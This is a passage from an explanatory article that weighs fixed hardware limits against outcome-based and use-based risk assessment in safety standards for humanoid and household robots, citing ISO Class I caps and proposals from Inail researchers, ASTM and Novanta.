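Some safety specialists want wider use of fixed numerical limits. Ferraro and colleagues, who work at Inail, Italy's workplace-injury insurer, suggest identifying low-risk uses that are safe "by design", probably by adding further criteria to ISO's three limits. Integrators would then have less work assessing simple applications. Fixed limits are also easy to check, because an inspector can measure a Class I robot with a scale, a camera and a force gauge without knowing what software it runs. The result will still hold after a software update.

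Aaron Prather of ASTM, who led the IEEE study group, instead starts from "How & Where The Robot Is Used" in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. Novanta, a technology supplier helping to write ISO 25785-1, says standards should define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. It worries that overly prescriptive requirements would hold back AI-driven control. Novanta has a commercial interest in rules that let the humanoid market grow, but its concern has some basis. Haddadin and colleagues thought ISO's fixed limits of 2006 were more than ten times too strict, and one of those limits, the 0.25 m/s speed, is back as a condition of Class I.

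Fixed caps also don't rule out accidents like the spilled kettle, since even a Class I arm can be strong enough to lift a kettle. Assessing how the robot will be used can catch this risk, but only if the assessor thinks of the kettle and the company acts on the result. In the EU the manufacturer usually does the assessment itself, and if Gruendel's account of Figure is right, even a well-funded maker may have no process for it.

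Lawmakers could set a default hardware cap for all household robots, and require any maker that wants to exceed it to have an outside body assess the robot for each additional kind of task. Ordinary updates would then need less scrutiny for blows and squeezes, so assessors could spend more time on hazards involving heat, medicines and stairs. Setting a cap that also protects toddlers would be difficult, because ISO's pain limits come from tests on healthy adults.
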